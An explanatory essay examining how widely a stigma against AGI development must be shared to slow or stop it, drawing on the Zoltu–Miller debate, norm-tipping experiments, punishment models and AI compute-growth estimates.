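# How widely shared a stigma must be to restrain a technology, and when partial stigma causes conflict instead

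## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Stigma is social disapproval of a person or an organisation for what they do, which leads others to treat them worse. It can attach to an occupation or a whole industry as well as to a private act; arms dealers and tobacco companies have long faced it. Some people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now want to stigmatise the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. They hope that if building such systems becomes shameful, engineers will choose other careers, investors will put their money elsewhere and suppliers will refuse to deal with the developers.

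Critics doubt that disapproval on any realistic scale would do this. The strictest version of their view is that only revulsion as strong as people feel at incest or child abuse could hold back a technology worth so much money, and that a milder or more local stigma would set people against one another while the work continued. Any technology that some people find abhorrent and others find useful raises a similar question about how many people must disapprove, and how much they must be willing to do about it, to hinder it.

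### The exchange between Zoltu and Miller

The strict version of the claim comes from a 2023 comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited time and money. Under a post about the risks of slowing AI down, the commenter Micah Zoltu argued with the psychologist Geoffrey Miller about whether moral condemnation could hold the technology back.

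Zoltu accepted that outrage can spread fast, as it had over cryptocurrency, Covid-19 and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. But he pointed out that in each case very large communities rejected the outrage and kept making progress. He argued that a stigma would have to resemble the one on incest or child molestation to meaningfully hinder AI. Nearly everyone would have to hold it and enforce it so strongly that a person interested in the subject would struggle to find anyone willing even to talk about it.

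Miller called the amount of stigma required an interesting empirical question, but his own guess was plainly lower. He argued that investors are easily scared off, because a stigmatised technology brings them bad publicity, a greater risk of regulation and poor ratings on the environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria that many funds apply to their holdings. Clever young people might avoid a job that made them unpopular with friends, unattractive to partners and an embarrassment to their parents. Without money and people, the industry would slow down. Terrorist cells and radical activists might carry on, but Miller did not expect them to get far without large institutions behind them.

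Zoltu replied that pornography proves mild disapproval does little to restrain a profitable industry. Miller answered that AI needs far more capital and skilled staff than a film crew does, so stigma has more ways to hinder it.

In a separate comment, Zoltu gave two more reasons for doubt. He thought that a cultural stigma takes a very long time to grow strong enough, and that there was not that much time. He also suspected that a stigma that society as a whole did not share would more likely lead to "conflict and bloodshed" than to a halt in AI. He made both points tentatively and gave no example of a partial stigma against a technology leading to violence.

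Zoltu also worried about who would be left in the field. He wrote that if stigma drives AI research out of respectable company, the people who are comfortable working in secret get to decide what to build. Others had raised the same fear before him. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a December 2022 AI Impacts essay that favours taking a slowdown seriously, discusses objections by the blogger Scott Alexander, including that safety advocates would mostly slow progress in the United States and leave the lead to people elsewhere, and that their criticism would mostly discourage the careful developers.

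### Miller's argument for a backlash

Miller set out his side at length in an essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). He wrote it for a contest in which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked how probable it was that someone would develop AGI by January 1, 2043. He thinks the answer depends on how hard the technical problem is and how much talent, money and hardware people devote to it. Many forecasters concentrate on the difficulty and assume that the resources will keep growing. Miller doubts this because the resources come from people, who can come to see AI work as evil.

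Miller thinks that much of the groundwork exists already, because two centuries of fiction, from *Frankenstein* on, have taught the public to fear artificial minds. A current event need only connect that fear to a real product, and he considers job losses the most likely trigger. Language models threaten lawyers, accountants, journalists and software engineers before manual workers, and these professionals are educated, politically active and, once out of work, free to organise. He expected job losses to cause a backlash within five to twenty years. He also expected disgust at sexual uses of AI, such as deepfake pornography or erotic chatbots with the voice of a user's neighbour or colleague, which would offend both Christian conservatives and feminists. Violence could be another trigger. If terrorists or stalkers attack people with drones and hacked cars, the industry will disown them, but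 the public may notice that AI let the attackers do harm from a safe distance.

Public outrage does not slow the development of a technology by itself, so Miller explains how it could do so through what he calls chokepoints. A chokepoint is a resource that a technology cannot do without and that few people control, such as specialist staff, capital, chips or payment services. He lists four: talent, funding, suppliers, and laws and regulations.

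On talent, Miller imagines a public that thinks of AI researchers roughly as it thinks of sex offenders or arms dealers, with parents disowning them, spouses divorcing them and landlords turning them away. Most could leave without losing much, since they could earn a good living in cybersecurity, games or other software work. He also believes that they would be easily hurt by hostility because they are used to admiration. Scientists who study behaviour genetics or intelligence, by contrast, have met hostility for decades, and those who stayed are the stubborn ones. But this also supports Zoltu's concern. If stigma leaves the older fields to people who do not mind it, it should eventually do the same to AI, and a smaller field full of thick-skinned researchers is close to what Zoltu feared.

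Miller expects stigma to affect funding in a similar way. Investors who already avoid weapons, tobacco or gambling could add AI to the list, and he expects particular caution from the family offices that manage the fortunes of the rich, because they plan for grandchildren. He then relies on contagion, the way moral disgust spreads to whatever touches its object. If a large listed company owns a small AI laboratory, the stigma spreads to the parent, some shareholders sell, the price falls, and others sell because the price has fallen. The parent must then get rid of the laboratory or see its own value collapse. Miller allows that a few contrarians would buy the cheap shares. The spiral depends on there being only a few of them, and his only reason for expecting this is the losses they would face if the stigma lasted.

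Stigma also spreads back along the supply chain. AI companies buy processors, cloud computing, office space, legal advice, accounting, banking and recruitment, and every supplier with a reputation to protect would have a motive to drop them. Miller extends this to caterers, janitors and daycare centres. Not all of these suppliers are chokepoints, since very few firms can make advanced chips but many can provide catering.

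Law differs from the other items on the list because it is not a resource that anyone supplies. Miller includes it because he thinks legislators seldom agree across party lines to restrict something until the public already despises it. His examples are chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. Once a law exists, stigma helps to enforce it. People who think AGI is evil will report friends and colleagues who work on it, and prosecutors can stretch existing offences, such as reckless endangerment, to cover that work. Miller writes that worldwide regulation of AI is probably impossible without worldwide stigma.

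The essay argues that a backlash could delay AGI, but it doesn't estimate how many researchers or how much money would have to leave to delay it by a year. The backlash has twenty years to start, and it only has to make AGI arrive later than the contest's judges expected. The stigma the essay describes, with its divorces, disowned children and comparison with mass murderers, is about as harsh as the one Zoltu had in mind. Elsewhere, Miller predicts that most researchers who care what others think would abandon AI if it became as disreputable as white nationalism, eugenics or sexism. Many people shun those who hold such views, but the views still have open defenders. Miller and Zoltu therefore roughly agree on how harsh the treatment must be, but they disagree about how many people must join in and whether a delay counts as success.

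In a thread about whether stigma has slowed the development of technologies other than AGI, one reader of the essay doubted that even a large backlash would lead to collective action. The reader thought nuclear power and some genetic engineering were plausible examples of backlash slowing a technology. But AI's short-term benefits looked too great to give up, the reader argued, and AI research is far easier to do in private than work that requires controlled materials, human subjects or a high-security biological laboratory. Miller replied that stigma had held back some academic fields. He claimed that left-wing opponents of behaviour genetics, evolutionary psychology and research on intelligence and sex differences had kept students out of those fields, cut off government grants and kept the work out of leading journals.

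Miller is an evolutionary psychologist, so he has a stake in the subject, and he gave no figures. If his account is right, it weakens Zoltu's argument, because the hostility came from only one political camp and the fields still grew more slowly. Miller did not say that the hostility had ended a field, and his account is not evidence that it can.

Miller's essay also rejects violence as almost always counter-productive for a movement that depends on looking morally superior. In a comment below it, he wrote that the task would be to find "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that anyone physically hurt researchers or executives. A reader replied that such calibration was neither feasible nor desirable. Miller did not explain who would do it, and it is not obvious who could control the level of stigma in a movement as worldwide and passionate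 as the one he predicted, even if it is as well organised as he expected.

### How widely held, and how strongly enforced

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "strong" for two properties of a social norm, its universality and its enforcement. A social norm is a rule that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Universality is the share of the relevant people who hold the norm. Enforcement is what people do to those who break it, and it ranges from coldness through shunning and boycott to legal punishment. A taboo is a norm that most people regard as unthinkable to break, or even to propose breaking. Zoltu describes a taboo when he imagines a world in which hardly anyone will discuss AI.

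Nearly every passenger in a quiet railway carriage thinks it wrong to shout into a telephone, but few do more than glare, and the caller generally finishes his call. That norm has high universality but weak enforcement. A small religious community may strongly enforce a norm that few people outside it share. If a member marries an outsider, parents and siblings never speak to them again, although the rest of the country sees nothing wrong with the marriage. The couple face a much harder choice than the caller, and what they do will depend a good deal on whether they have friends, work and a home outside the community.

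A developer whom one group shuns and another admires is in the couple's position. This is partial stigma, which some groups or countries hold and others reject. Weak stigma is stigma that people enforce only mildly, however many of them share it. Zoltu uses "weak" for both. In his remark about bloodshed, he defines a weak stigma as one that society as a whole does not share, which makes it partial. When he calls pornography weakly stigmatised, he doesn't define the term, and he could mean that few people object or that many people object a little. His two examples of a sufficient stigma are incest and child abuse. Almost everyone condemns both and treats offenders harshly, so the examples cannot show whether the number of people or the harshness matters more.

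How widely a stigma is shared also depends on whose opinions count. Zoltu thinks of society as a whole, while Miller's chokepoints involve much smaller groups. An engineer's decision to quit may depend on what a few dozen friends, relatives and colleagues think, and a pension fund's decision to sell may depend on its trustees. A norm that half the public rejects could be close to universal among the people who matter to the engineer. The reverse is also possible, and perhaps more likely in a technical field with a strong culture of its own. The public could disapprove of AI while an engineer whose friends all work in the field never meets anyone who mentions it.

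### Three claims to test

Zoltu makes three claims, and evidence for one may not support another. The universality claim is that only a stigma that nearly everyone holds and strongly enforces will restrain a technology. The profit claim is that anything less has little effect where there is money to make. The conflict claim is that partial stigma produces conflict instead of restraint.

"Restraint" can mean that a technology slows down, that people confine it to certain uses or places, or that its development stops. Zoltu writes of hindering AI development in one comment, and in another he moves from slowing research to stopping it within two sentences. In his 2023 essay, Miller mostly predicts slowing, although he says at one point that investigations and prosecutions might stop AGI development altogether. The claim that a stigma must be universal is far more plausible for stopping a technology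 than for slowing it. To stop a technology, its opponents must deter everyone able to build it, and a single willing government or well-financed company can undo their work. If this is true of AI, a stigma with large gaps will fail to stop it, even if the stigma is intense in some places.

This leaves open whether a partial stigma can slow a technology. Suppose half of the engineers who could build a certain kind of system refuse on moral grounds. The others keep building it, so the technology has not stopped. But their employers have fewer people to choose from, probably pay them more, and may well finish later. In that case the universality claim would be true of stopping, but the profit claim would still be false, because a partial stigma would have had a real effect on a profitable business. The effect could also be tiny if the engineers who refused were easy to replace. Only evidence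 about actual industries can settle how large it is. An industry's size is poor evidence, because a business that thrives under stigma might have grown larger without it. A fair test would compare the business with a similar one that carries no stigma, using measures such as wages or the cost of capital.

That partial stigma causes conflict is also a separate claim. People can disagree about a trade for generations and do no more than avoid each other socially. A partial stigma might also both slow a technology and cause conflict over it, in which case Zoltu would be right about the conflict but wrong that it replaces restraint. His wording weighs bloodshed against stopping AI and omits slowing it, the main outcome Miller had predicted.

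Nonviolent conflict can also defeat the purpose of a stigma. Miller later called for stigma more directly in *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), and a reader objected to his casting AI as a left-wing project. The reader warned that liberals with no settled view of AI might decide to support it because conservatives hated it. A partial stigma could then recruit defenders for the technology, which is easier to check than Zoltu's prediction of violence. Zoltu's claim is about likelihood, so a few violent episodes cannot establish it. Testing it also requires a count of the partial stigmas that led to no violence, and those leave fewer traces in the record.

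## How many people must share a norm before others obey it?

People decide what to do partly by watching one another, so a norm that few people follow today may be about to spread to everyone, or it may be stuck where it is. The number of current supporters isn't enough to determine which. Zoltu's universality claim, however, treats wide agreement as necessary before a norm can have any effect. Social scientists use the term critical mass for the share of a group that must adopt a norm before the rest follow, and have tried to work out what that share depends on.

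### Thresholds

The standard account comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which looks at choices between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have already chosen each one. Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the proportion of the group that person must see act before joining in. People with a threshold of zero act even if no one else has, and people with a threshold of 80 percent wait until four fifths of the group have acted. The threshold reflects everything a person weighs, so a worker with strong views and a precarious job may have the same threshold for joining a strike as a colleague who is secure but hardly cares.

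Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the crowd has one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

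Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who are acting at time t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). If 60 percent are acting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less will act in the next round. The process stops when F(r) = r, meaning that the people already acting are too few to bring in anyone new.

Granovetter finds a similar jump in a less contrived crowd, where thresholds follow a bell curve instead of being spread one person to each value. He keeps the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and changes only how much the thresholds vary. When they are fairly similar, hardly anyone is willing to start, and no more than about six people join. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, nearly all 100 join. A crowd with more varied thresholds can therefore be far easier to set off than one with the same average and less variation.

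Friendships can also affect whether a person joins. Suppose that 48 of 100 people have acted, and that someone with a threshold of 50 percent counts each friend twice. If 15 of this person's 20 friends have acted, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins.

Chance also affects whether people act. Granovetter supposes that thresholds are evenly spread across a city's population and that crowds of 100 form at random. In 37 percent of these crowds nobody is willing to start a riot, and in another 14 percent one person starts but nobody is willing to be second. More than half of the crowds therefore do almost nothing, although the city's population could in principle produce a riot that everyone joins. Two countries with the same attitudes to a technology could likewise end up with very different movements against it by chance alone.

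The model gives no universal figure for critical mass. It takes as given each person's threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. A survey that asks people whether they disapprove of something does not measure this threshold.

### Experiments on tipping

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a critical mass directly. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs and each typed a name for the same pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates, who all typed the same alternative name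 in every round.

The confederates made up between 15 and 35 percent of a group. In the five groups where they were below 25 percent, on average only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the last round. In the five where they were between 25 and 31 percent, most of the others switched. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, so the tipping point lay between that and 25 percent. In a simple model where people choose whatever name would have worked best with their last dozen partners, the tipping point is 24.3 percent in large groups. Longer memories raise the figure, but it stays well below half.

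Nobody in these groups had a stake in the old name. Once enough partners had switched, a participant who switched too gave up nothing and began earning money again. Some people must give up a career or an investment to obey a stigma, and the experiment involved no comparable loss. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal value and that real attachments to a custom can add resistance. When they gave the simulated people a bias towards the old name, the minority needed to replace it grew only slightly, but a mild preference for a name doesn't represent how strongly people resist losing a salary.

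Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, made it expensive to leave the old norm. They put 1,020 students into 54 small societies, most of them with 20 members. In each period every member met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. In every later period each person's preference had some chance of changing permanently to green, until everyone would have earned more from green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty. The penalty for choosing a colour grew with the number of people who had chosen the other one, so the first people to switch to green paid the most.

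The design has an exact tipping threshold. Let b be the extra money a person earns from the preferred colour, and let p be the largest possible penalty. Someone who does not expect to influence others does better by switching once the share of people choosing green reaches 0.5 − 0.5b/p. If b is 14 percent of p, the threshold is 43 percent. If b is 40 percent of p, it is 30 percent. The economists could therefore set the threshold through the payments and test whether enough people would switch early, at a loss, to reach it. Their simulations predicted that societies would nearly always reach a threshold below 35 percent, but would soon stop doing so as the threshold rose above that level.

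None of six societies changed when the threshold was 43 percent. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the economists' VoxEU summary of the study, reports that the share choosing green never rose above 20 percent in these societies, even when nearly everyone would have been better off with green. All six societies changed when the threshold was 30 percent, and five of six did when it was 23 percent. Most of the people who went first lost money by doing so, even where the change succeeded. They tended to be more willing to take risks and less inclined to conform.

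In six more societies, the participants chose the penalties themselves. They could have made change easy by tolerating it, but they set penalties that put the average tipping threshold at 40 percent, and only one society changed. People who still preferred blue first punished those who left it. Then people who had come to prefer green also raised the penalties for leaving blue, because they wanted to avoid the losses of a messy transition.

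The 25 percent in the first experiment is the size of a stubborn minority that was able to get the rest to switch, while the 35 percent in the second is the highest tipping threshold that ordinary participants, with no confederates among them, could be expected to reach. Andreoni and colleagues found that their model also predicts the outcome in every naming group, so the two sets of results are compatible. Both support the idea that a norm can start with far less than universal backing, and the second gives a reason why it often doesn't start at all.

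### The cost of enforcing a norm

A stigma needs people who will punish as well as people who will abstain, and those who punish lose something by doing so. A landlord who turns away a tenant loses rent, and a scientist who refuses to work with a colleague loses a collaborator. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, model how this loss changes as enforcers multiply. If m people act together against one offender, each loses k/m^a, where k is what a lone enforcer would lose. If a were 1, the enforcers would split a fixed total loss. Boyd and his colleagues assume that a is greater than 1, because an outnumbered offender can do little harm to the people who gang up on him, and they set it at 2 in their main calculations. Two enforcers then lose a quarter of k each, or half of k in total, and ten lose a hundredth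 of k each, or a tenth of k in total.

People in the model first signal, at some loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish, and they punish only if enough others have signalled too. In groups of 18, a rule that requires at least four enforcers secures about two thirds of the gains from cooperation that stricter rules could bring. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) shows that once a norm has taken hold, enforcers are at less of a disadvantage as offenders become rare, because they seldom have to punish anyone.

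In the model, a determined minority of about a fifth of a group can keep the rest in line. But a group with no enforcement is also stable, because when willing enforcers are rare, they bear the burden of signalling, find too few allies and get nothing in return. *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (Otto, 2026) describes the difficulty as circular: a sanction works only if people find it credible, and they find it credible only if they expect it to work.

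Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to a contested stigma. The first is that punishment harms an offender more than cooperating normally would, so giving in is usually the sensible response. But a highly paid engineer may be worse off resigning than losing a few friends. The second is that offenders have no defenders. If a developer has as many defenders as critics, the burden of punishing need not fall as the critics' numbers grow, and the defenders may retaliate. Researchers have studied such retaliation directly in experiments on feuds.

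### Majorities that do not know their own size

Many people may be willing to enforce a norm but each believe they are alone. This is an example of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and wrongly believe that few others do. *Modelling social norms*, a review of mathematical models, lists pluralistic ignorance as one way a custom can survive when most people privately dislike it. Another is false enforcement, in which people punish others for breaking a rule they don't themselves believe in, as some of the students in the colour experiment did.

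In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole (2025) describe several field examples of people misjudging what others approve of. Prentice and Miller found in 1993 that students overestimated how much other students approved of drinking, and that those who perceived more approval also drank more. Schroeder and Prentice later used students' anonymous answers to correct the mistake, after which students reported drinking less. In Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found that men substantially underestimated how many other men in their social networks approved of wives working outside the home. When the researchers told them the true figure, more of the men allowed their own wives to do so.

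Correcting people's beliefs about what others think can also weaken a stigma. During the 2016 American election, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin raised people's estimates of how many Trump voters lived in their area, which made them more likely to give money to an anti-immigrant organisation. Publishing a survey strengthens disapproval only where people had underestimated it, so polls on AI would help its critics only if people currently underestimate how many others disapprove of it.

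People may keep following a norm even when they know that others want to change it. Everyone in the colour experiment knew that preferences were moving towards green and how fast, yet the societies with a threshold of 43 percent stayed with blue. Andreoni and colleagues kept that threshold and tried several remedies. Five of six societies switched to green when members could vote in a poll on their preferred colour. Four of six switched when the instructions described the preferences that had emerged in other societies, although the VoxEU summary gives a total of ten of twelve for the two remedies, rather than nine. The poll probably worked because it gave everyone the same reason, at the same moment, to expect others to switch.

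Faster news about behaviour had the opposite effect. With instant feedback on everyone's choices, only one of six societies changed, and fewer people tried to start a change. They learned at once that almost everybody was still choosing blue. A campaign against a technology could have the same problem. Some engineers might be encouraged to leave by a report that most of their colleagues have doubts, but persuaded to stay by one showing that hardly any have left.

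### Stigma as a judgement of character

Thresholds describe how people respond to the number of others who act, but they don't explain why that number matters. Bénabou and Tirole derive one reason from how people judge one another. People differ in how much they care about the common good, and observers can't see this directly, but they can see who takes part in a harmful activity and who abstains. Observers therefore judge each abstainer by the average character of abstainers, and each participant by the lower average character of participants. Bénabou and Tirole call the first judgement honour and the second stigma. The social penalty for taking part is the gap between the two averages multiplied by how much people care about their image.

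Suppose, for example, that each person has a level of scruples v between 0 and 1, with density 2v, so that scrupulous people are more common than unscrupulous ones. Everyone below a cutoff c takes part in some disreputable trade. The share who take part is c², and their average level of scruples is 2c/3. The abstainers' average is 2(1 − c³)/(3(1 − c²)), which is higher by 2/(3(1 + c)).

If 1 percent of people take part, the cutoff is 0.1. Participants average 0.07 and abstainers 0.67, a gap of about 0.61. The gap falls to 0.44 if 25 percent take part, and to 0.35 if 81 percent do. Observers can conclude much less about someone who enters a common trade than about someone who enters a rare one, because people in a common trade are fairly ordinary, while those in a rare trade are the least scrupulous in society.

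This pattern depends on how scruples are distributed in the population. If every level of scruples is equally common, the gap is 0.5 however many people take part. If lower levels are more common, with density 2(1 − v), the gap grows as more people take part, because those who still abstain are increasingly exceptional.

| How scruples are spread | Gap when 1% take part | Gap when 25% take part | Gap when 81% take part |
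|---|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous people more common | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| All levels equally common | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unscrupulous people more common | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Bénabou and Tirole think the most realistic case is a distribution with a single peak, with most people somewhere in the middle. Social pressure is then strong when an act is very rare or very common, and weakest in between, when taking part and abstaining are both ordinary. A stigma that stalled after reaching half of society would therefore exert relatively weak pressure.

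The nature of the gap also changes as a trade grows. In the first row of the table, the average for the whole population is 0.67. Participants fall 0.60 below it when 1 percent take part, but only 0.07 below it when 81 percent do. Nearly all of the remaining gap is admiration for the people who stay out, so it does little to deter a participant who can live without admiration.

Suppose the example also includes profit, and people enter the trade when the profit exceeds their own scruples plus the gap, all in the same units. At a profit of 0.71, about half the population would enter if nobody cared about image, but only about 1 percent enter with the stigma. At 0.94, 88 percent would enter without the stigma and 24 percent enter with it. At 1.25, everyone would enter without it and 81 percent enter despite it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the profit claim is too simple.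 The stigma keeps some people out at all three levels of profit, but its effect weakens quickly. Raising profit by about a third, from 0.71 to 0.94, increases entry from 1 percent of the population to nearly a quarter, and each person who enters makes those in the trade look a little more respectable to the next.

Two studies that Bénabou and Tirole discuss found that norms nearly everyone had followed were similarly fragile. Besley, Jensen and Persson examined local taxes in England and Wales, where compliance had normally been 97 percent. After the government introduced an unpopular poll tax in 1990, evasion rose to about 15 percent. The poll tax ended in 1993, but evasion was still above its old level in 2009. Jia and Persson studied couples in China with a father from the Han majority and a mother from a minority, who by custom registered their children as Han. When the government began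 to offer benefits to minority children, more couples broke with the custom, and the increase was larger where more people had followed it before.

The character model assumes that everyone ranks conduct on the same scale. But under a partial stigma, some people see a job at an AI company as a sign of recklessness and others as a sign of talent or public spirit.

### People who profit from breaking the norm

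Every participant in the colour experiment eventually stood to gain from the change, but a stigma on a profitable trade must also sway people who would lose money by giving it up. Andreoni and colleagues did not test that case, but their formula extends to it. For someone who loses money by switching, b is negative, and the threshold becomes 0.5 plus half the ratio of the loss to the largest penalty. A person whose loss is a fifth of that penalty switches only after 60 percent of the others have, and one whose loss is three fifths of it waits for 80 percent. Someone whose loss exceeds the largest penalty never switches, even if everyone else does.

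A norm with harsher penalties can take hold with somewhat fewer followers. If the penalty doubles, someone who would have obeyed once 80 percent of people shared the norm will obey at 65 percent. However large the penalty, the figure stays above half, because people who still follow the old norm punish those who leave it. Heavy penalties on both sides therefore hold back a new norm while it has few followers and protect it once it has many. The formula is also based on people meeting at random. People who can choose their colleagues and friends will meet fewer critics than the formula predicts, and will hold out longer.

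The share of people needed to start a norm spreading therefore differs from the share needed to make those who profit from breaking it obey. A quarter of a group may be enough to start the spread if the others have nothing to lose. The share needed to make someone obey depends on what that person would give up. Someone who could earn almost as much in another job might leave when little more than half of the people around them disapprove. The near-universal stigma Zoltu describes is necessary only for people whose losses from obeying would be nearly as bad as the worst that others can do to them.

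## How many developers must be deterred to slow or stop a technology?

A stigma that some developers don't share may slow a technology even if it cannot stop it. How widely it must be shared to do either depends on how many developers could finish the work alone, and on how much progress depends on the total money, staff and equipment devoted to it.

### Stopping a technology

Suppose that N developers could each complete a technology, and that each stays out with probability q regardless of what the others do. The chance that nobody proceeds is q^N. If there are 20 developers and each has a 90 percent chance of staying out, that chance is only 12 percent.

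| Chance that each developer stays out | Nobody proceeds, of 5 | Nobody proceeds, of 20 | Nobody proceeds, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The stigma also has to last. If the 20 developers decide again every year, each with a 99 percent chance of staying out, the chance that none has proceeded after ten years is 13 percent. Zoltu's demand for near-universal compliance looks reasonable here, although only the developers, not the whole public, must comply.

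Real developers influence one another, which can change these figures a great deal. Suppose that each of the 20 still has a 90 percent chance of staying out overall, but that this chance depends on whether governments back the stigma. There is an 80 percent chance that they do, in which case each developer has a 99 percent chance of staying out. If they don't, each has a 54 percent chance. The chance that all 20 stay out then rises from 12 to 65 percent. Influence can also work against the stigma, because each developer who leaves increases the potential reward for those who remain. If two of the 20 always step in when the other 18 hold back, each developer may still stay out 90 percent of the time, but somebody always proceeds.

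In her AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI, Katja Grace models this influence as a game between two players who each choose whether to build AI. A player who builds gives up 1 unit. If either player builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 units. If there is no catastrophe, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. A player who expects the other to build loses 6 units on average by building too and 10 by holding back. A player who expects the other to hold back loses 1 unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. Each player therefore does best to do what they expect the other to do.

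With these payoffs, the players copy each other whenever the chance of catastrophe is between 45 and 90 percent. Below that range both build, and above it neither does. If stigma reduced each builder's payoff by another 5 units, the range would fall to between 20 and 40 percent. Players who put the risk at 50 percent would then hold back whatever the other did, even though the penalty is only half the prize. Grace says she made up the payoffs, but the game illustrates how a moderate stigma can deter people who already fear what they are building. It has much less effect on people who think the risk is small.

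### Developers who judge the risk differently

Restraint can fail even among well-meaning people if they disagree about a risk. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of N agents who can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent wants to act only if the step does more good than harm, but estimates its net value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful and each agent has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

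Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts by mistake 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent, and with 20 it is 97 percent. Bostrom and his co-authors call this tendency the unilateralist's curse. The agent with the most favourable estimate decides what happens, and among 20 agents that estimate is on average almost 1.9 standard deviations above the truth, even if none of them is greedy or generally biased towards optimism.

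Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, for example by holding a vote or by acting only on a very favourable estimate. A stigma could impose similar caution from outside. If social penalties deterred every agent whose estimate was below 1, the chance that none of the 20 acted would rise from 3 to 63 percent. The penalties would also hold back some good ideas. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress despite opposition from their contemporaries, though they suspect that such successes are easier to remember than failures.

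The curse is weaker if agents reason about one another. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that an agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts. If everyone else has held back, they probably had doubts, and that is a reason to distrust one's own enthusiasm. But if everyone always held back for this reason, their restraint would reveal nothing about their opinions, so agents who favour acting should do so only some of the time. With 15 agents whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, each should act on a favourable impression about 15 percent of the time. The chance that somebody takes a harmful step is then 43 percent, compared with 99 percent if all of them follow their impressions. AI developers, however, can see their rivals building, so they cannot infer from others' restraint that they have doubts, and each can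 tell itself that its own restraint would change nothing.

### Slowing a technology

Suppose a technology advances in step with the resources devoted to it, and these double every nine months. If stigma removes 30 percent of the resources once and growth then resumes at its old pace, the field needs 9 × log₂(1/0.7) months, or about 4.6, to regain what it lost. Recovering from a 50 percent loss takes nine months, and recovering from a 90 percent loss takes about two and a half years.

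A lasting cut in the growth rate eventually does more damage. If wary investors stretch the doubling time from nine months to twelve, the field takes a year to do what would have taken nine months, so it falls another three months behind every year. A goal that was six years away is now eight years away.

In this model, a stigma has some effect even if it drives out very few people, which contradicts the profit claim. Grace criticises the habit of treating any nonzero force as unlimited, which leads people to dismiss a delay as worthless unless it can last forever. A delay of 4.6 months is still small, and whether it is worth the trouble depends on what people do with the time.

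The nine-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The group estimates that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The total stock grew faster, tripling in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the stock kept tripling each year, the field would recover from a 30 percent loss in about 3.9 months.

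If the resources one developer gives up stay in the field, the technology may not be delayed at all. In 2026 xAI, the AI company that is now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic an entire data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Another company would probably also rent any computers that a shunned company abandoned, since demand that year was strong enough to raise the rental price of AI chips by about 30 percent. The loss to the field is more certain when researchers change profession.

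### Which case AI resembles

A handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems, and the cost of joining them has risen very quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. These sums include the cost of serving customers, which took roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But they are a better guide to the cost of leading than the price of a single training run is, because most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments.

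Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing power is also the main driver of progress, although new algorithms and data matter too. Frontier AI is therefore fairly close to the technology in the second illustration. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had about 28 percent of the computing power of the five best-equipped American developers at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had closed then and nobody had taken over its computers, the group would have lost a little over four months of growth in computing power at the nine-month pace.

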